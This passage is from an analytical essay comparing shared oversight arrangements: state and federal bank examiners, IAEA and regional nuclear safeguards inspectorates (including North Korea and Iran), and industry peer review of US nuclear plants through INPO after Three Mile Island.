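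Federal examiners were stricter than state examiners, although both were supposed to apply the same rules. Federal examiners made 62 percent of all downgrades and 69 percent of downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. The gap was widest for the management component, where examiners have to rely most on judgement. State examiners also gave 55 percent of the upgrades, so the average rating worsened after a federal visit and partly recovered after a state one.

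Under federal supervision, banks held more capital, reported more bad loans and earned lower returns. Some began adjusting their expenses and bad-loan figures in the two quarters before federal examiners arrived. This window-dressing would have improved their federal ratings, so the true difference in strictness may be larger than the measured one.

The gap between the two ratings predicted trouble, although the figures for false closures show that a stricter examiner isn't necessarily more accurate. A bank was 40 percent more likely to become a "problem bank" later, with a rating of 4 or 5, when federal examiners had been harsher than state ones by one standard deviation more than usual. This held even after the researchers allowed for how often the two supervisors had disagreed in either direction. States with more lenient examiners also had more bank failures, and their banks had repaid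 less of the bailout money from the 2008 crisis. Agarwal and colleagues warned that these links don't prove that leniency caused the failures. The comparison of ratings is much firmer because it comes from the rotation between supervisors.

The researchers found two main reasons for the leniency. State examiners were softer when the local economy was weak. A one-standard-deviation rise in state unemployment widened the gap by about 50 percent. Examiners were also softer in states that spent less of their budget on training or had fewer experienced examiners. The researchers found no sign that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them. States whose examiners more often moved to jobs in finance were stricter, perhaps because they had better examiners.

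The effect of unemployment is an example of scale mismatch. A state loses jobs and lending when a local bank closes, but if the bank stays open too long, much of the extra loss falls on a national insurance fund. The state supervisor therefore has a reason to wait, especially in a recession, when delay is most dangerous.

State bank regulators disputed the study, and their professional association, CSBS (2012), sent the researchers comments on an early version. American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* reports that the regulators questioned some of the data and were especially unhappy that two of the four authors worked in the Federal Reserve system. The complaint about bias is reasonable, but bias doesn't explain the results well. The ratings were already on record, the law had set the rotation, and the FDIC, where neither of the two worked, was also stricter than the states.

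*Supervising Failing Banks* (2026) used the nearly random assignment of examiners early in the 2008 crisis to study how strictness affects banks already in trouble. Strict supervision made a bank about three percentage points more likely to fail and brought the failure forward by about 432 days. A bank "fails" when the authorities close it, so the result shows overseers using their power to stop a bank from operating and isn't in itself a point against strictness. *Supervision Matters* (2026), a commentary on the study, noted that earlier intervention reduced the cost to the deposit insurance fund but also tightened credit. Agarwal and colleagues had found no effect of federal supervision on loan growth, so the evidence on how strictness affects borrowers is mixed.

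### Taking turns instead of examining together

The move to rotation made it possible to compare two ways of sharing oversight. Before the change, federal and state supervisors both oversaw a bank in every examination period. Afterwards, they alternated. Agarwal and colleagues compared banks that made this change with similar national banks and savings institutions that did not, over the eight quarters before and after.

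Banks received more favourable ratings under rotation than when both supervisors were present. They also reported fewer bad loans and held slightly less capital. Their running costs fell, which was the purpose of the reform. The researchers concluded that rotation was more lenient. They assumed that the stricter supervisor had usually prevailed when both were present, which is plausible because a bank had to satisfy both.

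Suppose one overseer misses 10 percent of defects and another misses 40 percent. If both examine the bank at once and either can act, together they miss 4 percent. If they take turns, they miss an average of 25 percent per visit. Both will have examined the bank after two visits, but by then a defect may have had an extra year to grow, and the lenient overseer may have reversed the strict one's decision.

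Agarwal and colleagues found that rotation could not be defended by comparing it to a clinic where a nurse handles routine visits and a doctor sees the patient less often. A nurse would not normally overrule the doctor's diagnosis, as state examiners did with their upgrades, and a sensible clinic would not have the nurse become less careful during an epidemic. They suggested that shared systems include tripwires to bring in the more distant supervisor in bad times and for large banks.

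### Lenders and the Office of Thrift Supervision

Small state banks could not choose which examiner came next, but before the 2008 crisis some large lenders chose to be supervised by the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). Congress created this agency in 1989, after an earlier crisis, to license and supervise thrifts, savings institutions that specialise in home loans. *Regulator failed to rein in banks' risky practices* (2008) reported that the OTS depended on fees from the firms it supervised.

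The mortgage lender Countrywide announced in November 2006 that it would give up its national bank charter and become a thrift. American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS* (2006) put the assets Countrywide was moving at $88.9 billion. The company said it would be better placed to grow as a thrift. But the official inquiry into the financial crisis, which Agarwal and colleagues cite, found other reasons. The OCC had been examining Countrywide's property appraisals more closely, and the Federal Reserve disapproved of a risky type of adjustable mortgage that it sold. The Office of Thrift Supervision's *OTS Approves Countrywide Application* (2007) announced the agency's approval on March 5, 2007.

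Washington Mutual, a thrift with about $300 billion in assets, shows a different weakness. The OTS was its main supervisor, and the FDIC also oversaw it as its deposit insurer. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a report by a US Senate subcommittee, counted more than 500 serious deficiencies that OTS examiners identified at Washington Mutual and its subsidiary Long Beach between 2004 and 2008. The bank repeatedly promised to correct them and didn't. The OTS took no enforcement action until the bank was losing billions of dollars, and it resisted the FDIC's attempts to examine the bank. Washington Mutual's collapse in September 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history. If the bank hadn't been sold to JPMorgan Chase, its failure would have used up the entire deposit insurance fund.

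The miss rate q has to include dangerous defects that an overseer notices but doesn't act on, as well as those it fails to notice. An overseer that notices 95 percent of dangerous defects but acts on only half of those lets 52.5 percent through. Washington Mutual formally had two supervisors, but the more reluctant one could obstruct the other. The second could have made up for the first's inaction only if it had access to the bank and the power to act without the first's cooperation.

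The Cato Institute's *Don't Blame Competition Between Regulators* argued that lenders' ability to choose their supervisor could not have caused the crisis. Britain had a single bank supervisor, so Northern Rock, the British lender that collapsed, had no other to choose. Among developed countries, only the United States, Germany and Liechtenstein had more than one, and only the American supervisors really competed. This is a good argument against blaming the whole crisis on competition, but it doesn't show that competition was harmless at Countrywide, because a single supervisor can be lax for other reasons.

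In 2010, Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) and made it harder for banks to change regulators, but banks could still switch. After the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency absorbed the OTS in October 2011, many small banks reportedly moved from federal to state charters.

### When a change of supervisor helps

Some evidence also favours letting banks choose their supervisor. Richard Rosen's *Switching primary federal regulators* (2005) examined 2,298 changes of supervisor between 1977 and 2003. More than one bank in ten switched at least once, some to sell insurance or expand nationwide and others to lower their compliance costs.

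Rosen tested for what former Federal Reserve chairman Arthur Burns had called a "competition for laxity". If supervisors attracted banks by tolerating risk, banks that switched supervisors should have failed more often. If supervisors competed by being more competent or flexible, those banks should have earned more without failing more often. Excluding switches connected with mergers, Rosen found that return on assets rose by about a tenth of its average level within five years of a switch, and that all the gain came from switches after 1991. Of all the banks that switched up to 2001, 1.46 percent failed within five years, compared with the 1.82 percent he would have expected from their condition at the time. The difference was not statistically significant, but it gave no sign of a race to the bottom.

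Rosen had offered an explanation two years earlier in *Is Three a Crowd?* (2003), where he argued that some examiners want a "quiet life" and discourage any change that would give them more work or expose them to blame. Supervisors also seemed to specialise, so a bank with a new strategy could do better under one that understood it. Being able to choose an overseer lets a safe company leave one with a high rate of false stops, but dangerous companies can also switch.

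Supervisors had a financial incentive to keep companies happy. When Chase Manhattan moved to a state charter in 1995, the OCC lost fees worth 2 percent of its budget. When its successor, JPMorgan Chase, returned to a national charter in 2004, New York's banking department lost 27 percent of its revenue. A supervisor that can lose a quarter of its income when one company leaves is in a weak position to order that company to stop an activity.

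Rosen could also follow failures only until 2004, and very few banks of any kind failed in the last decade of his study. His model predicted that 0.3 percent of the banks that switched after 1991 would fail within five years, so if a supervisor had overlooked reckless lending, bank failures would have been unlikely to reveal it.

*The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings* (Rezende, 2014) used examinations up to 2012, which include the crisis. Among national banks with a mediocre rating of 3, about a third of those that kept their charter received a better rating at the next examination, compared with about two thirds of those that switched to a state charter. Banks that switched from state to national charters also benefited. To check that switching itself improved ratings, Rezende used differences in supervisors' fees, which can lead a bank to switch for reasons unrelated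 to its health, and the effect remained large. Among banks with the same rating, those that had switched were more likely to fail.

Rosen's and Rezende's findings are compatible. If a new supervisor rates incoming banks generously, a bank that switches and is rated 2 will on average be riskier than other banks rated 2, even if switching did not make it riskier. The harm is then mainly that supervisors are slower to detect problems, because they examine well-rated banks less often and intervene later. Colonial Bank, for example, changed its set of supervisors in 1997, 2003 and 2008. The OCC was preparing to downgrade it before the last change, and it failed in 2009.

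Some of this damage comes from lost information rather than deliberate leniency. Vineyard Bank moved from a state to a national charter in 2006 with a rating of 2 from the OCC, and failed three years later. An OCC official told auditors that the agency had not known about some steps the bank's previous supervisors had taken to deal with its problems, and that knowing would have affected the rating. Under federal guidance from 2009, a new supervisor should consult the FDIC and the Federal Reserve before accepting a troubled bank, and existing ratings should stay in place after a switch. If supervisors follow this guidance, a bank can still switch to get away from an obstructive examiner, but its record will transfer to the new supervisor.

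## Nuclear material: international and regional inspectors in the same plants

In 1992, two organisations whose nuclear inspectors had been duplicating each other's work in the same European plants agreed to share it. American bank examiners made a comparable change when they stopped visiting banks together and began to take turns. The nuclear inspectors' job, known as safeguards, is to check that nobody diverts nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons. Other bodies deal with the risk of reactor accidents.

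The legal basis for IAEA inspections is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. Every member except the five recognised nuclear powers promises not to make nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. People who call for an "IAEA for AI" usually have this inspectorate in mind.

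### Counting uranium and plutonium

Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction most easily. Enrichment plants raise that share to between 3 and 5 percent for most power reactors, and the same machines can raise it to about 90 percent, the level bomb makers prefer. Plutonium, the other bomb material, forms inside reactor fuel, and a chemical plant can separate it.

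The IAEA measures nuclear material in "significant quantities", each roughly the amount from which someone might make one bomb. A significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (enriched to 20 percent or more). At 60 percent enrichment, about 42 kg of uranium contains 25 kg of uranium-235. For highly enriched uranium, inspectors aim to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month, as the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran in a letter.

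The basic method is the one a warehouse uses. The operator declares what it has, records what comes in and goes out, and periodically measures what is there. The difference between the books and the measurement is "material unaccounted for":

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock

A plant that starts with 1,000 kg of nuclear material, receives 500 kg and ships 480 kg should have 1,020 kg. If it measures 1,017 kg, the 3 kg unaccounted for might be dust in a pipe, a measurement error or a theft. Accounting is much harder in plants that handle powders and liquids than at a reactor, where inspectors can count whole fuel assemblies. If 8,000 kg of plutonium passes through a plant in a year, a measurement error of 0.5 percent comes to 40 kg, or five significant quantities.

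Inspectors put seals on containers and cameras in storage halls. If a seal is intact and the camera shows that nobody moved the container, inspectors can trust the last measurement. If they lose this "continuity of knowledge", they have to measure again.

### The quarrel over duplicated inspections

The European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, had its own inspectors before the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed. They now work for the European Commission and check civil nuclear material throughout the member states. During the treaty negotiations, Euratom's members wanted their own system to do the verification, but the Soviet Union objected that western Europe would be inspecting itself. The final text allowed states to conclude safeguards agreements with the IAEA individually or as a group, but did not specify how much of the verification the IAEA would do itself.

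In 1973, seven Euratom members without nuclear weapons agreed with the IAEA on how the two inspectorates would work together. The compromise, set out in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark* (1973), was bound to cause friction. It required the IAEA to verify the findings of Euratom's system, including through independent measurements, but also required both sides to avoid unnecessary duplication. Under a protocol, IAEA inspectors were to work by observing Euratom's inspectors whenever that was enough.

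The agreement also limited how much time the IAEA could spend on routine inspections. A reactor could receive at most 50 inspector-days a year. For plants handling plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, the yearly maximum was 30√E inspector-days or 450, whichever was greater. E is the larger of the plant's stock and yearly throughput, measured in "effective kilograms", a unit that gives more weight to more highly enriched uranium. A plant with 900 effective kilograms could receive up to 900 inspector-days a year, and one with four times as much material could receive up to twice as many.

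The IAEA observed Euratom at some plants and formed joint teams with it at others, and both arrangements required many inspectors. Two IAEA officials, Thorstensen and Chitumbo, wrote in *Safeguards in the European Union* that the IAEA took more than 300 samples in Euratom countries in 1990. They assumed that Euratom took at least as many, and estimated that about half the total would have been enough. The two organisations were also duplicating work by developing separate video surveillance systems.

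In April 1992 the IAEA and Euratom agreed on the New Partnership Approach. Its main rule was "one job, one person", which meant that a single inspector would do each task for both organisations, with quality checks so that both could rely on the result. They would also share laboratories, training and equipment, and replace some visits with instruments. But the IAEA's Director General, Hans Blix, told his board that anything "tantamount to a delegation of our safeguards tasks" would be unacceptable, and that the IAEA had to be able to draw its own conclusions.

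Thorstensen and Chitumbo published these figures for the IAEA's yearly effort. Mixed-oxide fuel contains plutonium as well as uranium.

| Where | Inspector-days before | Inspector-days after |
|---|---|---|
| First mixed-oxide fuel plant | 650 | 330 |
| Second mixed-oxide fuel plant | 410 | 290 |
| Low-enriched fuel plant in Germany | 450 | 65 |
| All Euratom states without nuclear weapons | about 3,000 | about 1,200 |

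The reform explains only part of the fall. Two large facilities had also closed, and the first mixed-oxide plant was not fully operating. Still, the 86 percent reduction at the German plant is hard to explain unless inspectors had been duplicating a lot of each other's work. The IAEA moved some of the freed inspectors to the new states of the former Soviet Union, where they were probably more useful than they had been repeating checks in Germany.

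The number of inspector-days doesn't measure whether either organisation became more likely to miss something. When one inspector measures for both organisations, they lose a second, independent measurement, and the quality checks have to make up for that. However, the old arrangement was less independent than it looked, since an IAEA inspector who watched a Euratom colleague read a gauge was relying on the same gauge.

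### One inspection, step by step

The annual inventory check at a plant making low-enriched reactor fuel shows how the two organisations divided the work under the 1973 agreement and the 1992 reform.

1. **Accounts.** The operator reported its stocks and movements to Euratom, which checked the reports, kept central accounts and sent the changes to the IAEA every month.
2. **Planning.** Euratom sent a list of the items due for inspection, so that the IAEA could work out what random sample it needed. The IAEA gave a week's notice and named its inspectors. For plants with plutonium or highly enriched uranium the notice was 24 hours, and the IAEA could make some visits unannounced.
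3. **Counting.** The operator listed everything in stock. The inspectors compared the list with the plant's records and picked items at random.
4. **Measuring.** One inspector did each measurement, with instruments and methods that both organisations had approved. The IAEA kept the right to bring its own equipment. Inspectors could not operate machinery or give orders to staff, so they had to ask the operator to move a drum.
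5. **Sampling.** The inspectors took samples for both organisations from the same randomly chosen batches and sent them to shared laboratories.
6. **Concluding.** Euratom judged whether the material was still in the use the operator had declared, and passed its findings to the IAEA. The IAEA judged whether the state had diverted any of it to weapons.

At reactors, Euratom's inspectors could also install and remove sealed cameras on their own. Devices in the cameras recorded where this happened, and the two organisations reviewed the footage together in Luxembourg. A single inspector from either organisation could carry out three of the four inspections each year.

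The IAEA (2024) describes its conclusions as independent and based on its own verification and findings. It does make the final judgement independently, but it shares some of the evidence with regional inspectors, so a badly calibrated instrument could mislead both organisations.

### Neighbours as inspectors in Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil developed uranium enrichment outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and each suspected the other of wanting a bomb. In 1991 they created a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). That December, the two countries and ABACC signed a four-party agreement with the IAEA, before either country had joined the treaty.

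ABACC's inspectors work in their own country's nuclear industry and leave those jobs temporarily for individual missions. Argentines inspect Brazilian plants and Brazilians inspect Argentine ones. In 2024, according to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), they carried out 112 inspections, 17 of them unannounced, over 543 inspector-days. They spent 387 of those days in Brazil, although it has half as many facilities as Argentina, partly because inspectors had to be present almost continuously while the Angra 2 reactor moved used fuel into dry storage.

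In Argentina and Brazil, too, ABACC and the IAEA inspect together and share equipment. ABACC owns 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras in the two countries. Its secretary, Marzo (2025), counted more than 3,500 inspections since the agency began, most of them with the IAEA.

### Are these states inspecting themselves?

The South American arrangement is attractive because the inspectors have both the expertise and the motive to catch cheating. An Argentine engineer knows how a fuel plant works and where someone might hide a few kilograms of nuclear material, and Argentina would be among the first to suffer from a Brazilian bomb. This is close to the strongest finding in the research on shared resources, that communities did well when the monitors were users themselves or answered to users. A country may also admit inspectors from a former rival more readily than those from the International Atomic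 Energy Agency, because its own engineers get to inspect the rival's plants in return.

Euratom's advantages are its decades of records and its frequent or continuous presence in the plants. Unlike the IAEA, it also has power over companies. Its founding treaty lets the Commission place a company that breaks the safeguards rules under outside administration for up to four months, or withdraw the company's nuclear material.

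The Soviet complaint about self-inspection was nevertheless reasonable. Regional inspectors are better placed to catch a company hiding uranium from its government than a government hiding it from the world, because their organisations belong to the states they inspect. Argentina and Brazil each nominate two of the four members of ABACC's governing commission, and if both governments ever wanted to be lenient, nobody inside ABACC would be in a strong position to object. Marzo describes the agency as independent of both governments, but the IAEA is the better protection against collusion because it also enters the plants and reports to other countries.

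Blix was right to insist on independent conclusions. Regional inspectors can do much of the IAEA's routine work with little loss, but the IAEA still needs the right to take its own measurements, which is most valuable in the rare case where the region's governments are the ones cheating.

Neither inspectorate is likely to find an undeclared plant by counting declared material. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq, a treaty member, had been working on a bomb at both declared and undeclared sites. Iraq might have produced one in late 1993, according to an account from the Acronym Institute. This was a common-cause failure, because everyone had relied on Iraq's own list of plants. The remedy was an additional protocol to safeguards agreements, which gives the IAEA more information and access to more locations, but states can decline to sign it.

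### North Korea leaves

Article X of the treaty lets a member withdraw if, in its own judgement, "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to the other members and the UN Security Council.

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but the IAEA's inspections began only in 1992. Samples that inspectors wiped from equipment soon suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. According to the Acronym Institute, American satellite pictures also indicated that a two-storey building had become a one-storey one. The IAEA asked for a special inspection, which goes beyond the usual locations. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it gave notice that it was leaving the treaty.

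North Korea suspended the withdrawal that June, one day before it would have taken effect, and in 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium plants. The deal collapsed in late 2002 and North Korea expelled the inspectors. In January 2003 it revived the old notice and announced that it would be out of the treaty the next day, since only one day of the notice period had been left. It tested a nuclear device in October 2006.

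In 1992 the inspectors detected a false declaration with a few samples and some photographs, which is about as well as safeguards can work. But a state can acquire plants and knowledge as a member, then withdraw and keep them, and three months gives other governments very little time to agree on a response.

### Iran stays in and keeps the inspectors out

Iran has reduced oversight without leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In February 2021 it stopped applying the additional protocol, and the IAEA lost access to the workshops where Iran makes centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance because it had failed to cooperate over undeclared material and activities at several sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June.

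The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) describes what followed. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) attributes the suspension to the IAEA's failure to condemn the attacks and to safety concerns. That September, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on steps for resuming inspections. The IAEA (2025) told its board in November that inspectors had returned to many undamaged plants. Iran ended the Cairo agreement on 20 November 2025, the day the board passed a new resolution on Iran's programme. American and Israeli attacks resumed on 28 February 2026, and the IAEA again stopped its work in Iran.

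By June 2026, inspectors had returned only to the Bushehr power plant. The IAEA didn't know where all of Iran's enriched uranium was, or the precise location of one declared enrichment plant near Isfahan. Before the 2025 attacks, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of one such quantity within a month, but by early December 2026 nearly eighteen months had passed since the first attacks.

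Iran maintains that the attacks have made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States replied in September, in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), that the IAEA saw no current technical or safety reason to keep inspectors away. Iran's argument has some merit for bombed sites during a war, and a report saying where the uranium is could also help someone who wants to bomb it. The argument is much weaker for plants that the 2025 strikes left undamaged, since inspectors had already revisited several of them that autumn.

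Nothing had changed by late November. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* describes a report in which the IAEA proposed a gradual return to inspections and repeated that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. On 15 November Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war was definitively over and Iran's conditions were met. He suggested that the IAEA probably wanted to learn how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). The IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, had told the Security Council in October that the agency had seen no attempt to rebuild the damaged plants. That is reassuring about the plants, but it is little evidence about the uranium, which Iran could store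 elsewhere.

Iran could still withdraw from the NPT. UA.News' *Iran registers 10 proposals to withdraw from NPT* reported in October that ten such proposals were before the Iranian parliament. Vesti Kavkaza's *Iran ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal* reported the following month that the chairman of parliament's national security commission had said parliament would pass a bill quickly once the state decided to leave. For now, Iran has most of the practical benefits of leaving while it remains a member, and it can still threaten to withdraw, which it could no longer do once it left.

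### Why detection ends at the Security Council

An IAEA inspector who finds uranium missing can't close the plant. The finding goes to the Director General and then to the Board of Governors. Under the 1973 agreement, as under Iran's, the board can act without proof of a bomb if the IAEA is "not able to verify" that the state has diverted nothing, so a government gains no legal protection by keeping inspectors out.

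The board can demand urgent action and cut off the IAEA's own technical help. It can also recommend that the General Conference, where all member states sit, suspend a state's membership privileges, which takes a two-thirds vote. Governments never gave the IAEA power to impose sanctions or use force, so the board reports cases that may need them to the Security Council. The council can authorize either with nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States.

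When the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in 2006, the council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and passed a series of sanctions resolutions when it didn't. The board reported Iran again on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to three. The Arms Control Association judged in *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) that the council was unlikely to act, since China and Russia had voted against the referral. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

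Reporting can also be slow. Under the IAEA's statute, the board "shall" report non-compliance, yet it put off doing so three times after its finding of June 2025, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). The four sponsors defended the delay of more than a year as patience that gave Iran a chance to cooperate. Such a delay fits badly with an inspection system that aims to raise the alarm within a month, though it may be sensible diplomacy.

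### Suppliers who can refuse to sell

Countries that sell nuclear technology have more direct power. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids its members to export nuclear material, or equipment specially made for producing it, to a country without nuclear weapons unless the material comes under safeguards. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates export rules and has 48 member governments, went further in 1992 by agreeing to supply such countries only if all their nuclear material was under safeguards, not just the goods being sold. Governments also write safeguards conditions into trade agreements, such as Euratom's *Agreement for cooperation in the peaceful uses of nuclear energy* (1996) with the United States.

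A common rule makes it harder for a buyer to shop around for the least demanding seller. It depends on all the sellers applying it, and they don't always do so. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception for India, which has nuclear weapons, never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepts safeguards on only part of its programme.

Trade may also help explain why inspectors still get into Bushehr. Russia built the plant and supplies its fuel, and as a treaty member it can do so only under safeguards. This gives Iran a practical reason to admit inspectors there that doesn't apply to undamaged research facilities in Tehran. Iran makes its own centrifuges, so no foreign supplier has similar leverage over its enrichment programme.

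## Nuclear power plants: operators who inspect each other under national regulators

IAEA inspectors at Iran's Bushehr nuclear power plant count the fuel. The operator is responsible for running the reactor safely, and Iran's regulator is supposed to check that it does. Other countries with nuclear power divide the work the same way, but in the United States the operators also inspect each other, which they began doing after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979.

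In March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, the operators misread their instruments and cut the flow of emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. The same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio eighteen months earlier, but nobody had warned the crew at Three Mile Island. A presidential commission under the mathematician John Kemeny urged the industry to set and police its own standards. That December, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta.

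Operators set up INPO largely because they feared one another's mistakes. The political scientist Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, described an industry in which one careless operator could turn the public against all the rest. An accident could also cost them money, because the Price-Anderson Act requires every other operator to contribute if the costs exceed the responsible operator's own insurance. Devanney, who blogs in favour of nuclear power, calls this a "suicide pact" and credits it with INPO's creation.

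The utilities were therefore more like Ostrom's villagers than most manufacturers, because each could suffer from another's carelessness. But an operator risks its money and reputation, while the people living downwind risk their homes. Operators who fear bad publicity also have a reason to keep problems quiet.

### Grades for the chief executive

INPO sends a team that includes engineers on loan from other utilities to each plant about every two years. The team watches shifts at work, goes through records and presents its findings to the utility's chief executive at an exit meeting. INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5, and returns sooner than usual if the grade is poor.

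The grades are confidential, but at an annual conference INPO's president tells the assembled chief executives how their plants compare. Ellis, a former INPO president, listed the chief executives' involvement, pressure from other companies and insurance rates among the reasons INPO works. The utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, receives the evaluation reports and can charge more for a badly run plant. According to the NRC, the industry oversees INPO but gives it enough authority to press any single member for change.

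The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can close a plant, which the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) can't do, and it usually keeps two resident inspectors at each one. A former NRC official told Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that the NRC also relies on INPO for part of the work, particularly the oversight of training. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". He had spent more than a year at INPO on loan from a utility, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*.

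### Asleep at Peach Bottom

The best-documented test of this arrangement is Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant where Philadelphia Electric ran two working reactors. INPO's warnings are public because the company later had to hand them over. Austin, one of the company's top executives, sent the NRC a letter that INPO's president, Zack Pate, had written to the company's board, setting out the whole history (Austin, 1988).

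In December 1984, INPO's evaluators found clear signs of decline and told the chief executive. A year later Pate wrote to him that standards were "unacceptably low", and INPO gave the plant its lowest grade. Senior managers were defensive. INPO returned to check progress in April 1986, and that autumn it raised the grade slightly, to 4.

The NRC saw much the same problems. In its own assessment in June 1986, it criticized sloppy work and complacency, and in November its chairman met the chief executive privately to express concern. The plant kept running even though two overseers had independently found the problems and raised them with the company's leaders.

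On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on shift. Neither the NRC's inspectors nor the industry's own had uncovered this. Philadelphia Electric, which ran the plant, had hired six engineers from General Electric to make the control room more professional, and they went to the NRC after failing to get the utility's managers to act. Witnesses in the utility's internal investigation described video games, paper-ball fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

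INPO was still finding widespread problems at the company eight months after the reactors were shut down, and Pate had to argue with a senior executive before INPO could see the investigation's records. In January 1988 he wrote to the board that the company had disciplined operators and plant managers but apparently nobody at headquarters. He asked the board to pass his letter to the insurer, the NRC and the utilities that owned shares in Peach Bottom. The chairman and Austin both left within months. The NRC let the plant restart in 1989, after a shutdown that cost the company about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

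Only the NRC could stop the reactors, but INPO could tell a board of directors, with the authority of fellow operators, that its executives were the problem, and could make sure that people with power over the company heard the same thing. Rees's account, based on well over a hundred interviews, is favourable to self-regulation, but he too treated the NRC's background presence as essential to INPO's authority. At Peach Bottom, INPO gave warnings for more than two years before the NRC acted.

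Pate also complained in his letter that there were too many overseers. To satisfy the NRC, the company was adding quality inspectors on every shift, a management assistance staff, an enlarged review board, outside advisers, and people to check the checkers. He wrote that some of this was necessary but that all of it together was excessive and would weaken the managers who were supposed to be responsible. The six General Electric engineers had been an earlier measure of this kind. The operators resented them and probably behaved worse as a result, although without them the NRC might not have learned about the sleeping.

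### Better numbers and no comparison group

American reactors have improved greatly since INPO began. Around 1980 the average reactor produced less than 60 percent of the electricity it could have produced running at full power all year, and since the early 2000s it has produced around 90 percent. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from several per reactor each year to fewer than one. No American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island.

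It is hard to say how much of this is due to INPO. Camacho reports that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled its effect in 1998 and credited it with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. But every utility joined at about the same time, so there are no similar plants outside INPO for comparison. The NRC also tightened its rules after the same accident, operators gained experience, owners closed some poor plants, and competition in electricity markets later rewarded companies for keeping their reactors running. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), even INPO's Jeff Place gives most of the credit to the utilities and shares the rest among several industry bodies.

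The absence of meltdowns is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the true average were one meltdown in the American fleet every 16 years, the chance of having none in the 47 years since 1979 would be e^(−47/16), or about 5 percent. If it were one every 47 years, the chance would be 37 percent. The record therefore makes a very high accident rate unlikely, but it isn't enough to distinguish a good safety system from an excellent one.

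At least one plant has narrowly escaped an accident. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The damage had been growing for years, and INPO and the NRC had both missed it.

### Reviews between countries

The explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 showed operators everywhere that a foreign accident could ruin them too. In 1989 they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which arranges for plant engineers to visit plants in other countries. Like INPO, it keeps its reports confidential and has no power to close plants.

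Governments added the Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994 and in force since 1996. It leaves responsibility for safety with the operator and the country where the plant is, and requires that country to separate its regulator effectively from bodies that promote nuclear power. Every three years each member is due to write a report on its own plants and regulator. The other members read it, send written questions and discuss the answers at a meeting in Vienna. There are no inspectors or penalties, so the quality of the review depends heavily on what each country chooses to report. The NRC and INPO together wrote the American report, the NRC's *The United States of America Ninth National Report* (2022).

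The IAEA also sends review teams when a government invites them. Some examine how a plant operates, and others examine the national regulator. Unlike the IAEA's safeguards inspectors, these teams have no treaty right to enter. The host government can decide which plant a safety team visits, and it can ignore the team's advice.

### What the overseers knew about Fukushima

By March 2011 Japan had all of these layers. On 11 March an earthquake cut the outside power supply to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and less than an hour later a tsunami around 14 metres high flooded its emergency generators and electrical equipment. Three reactors lost cooling and melted down.

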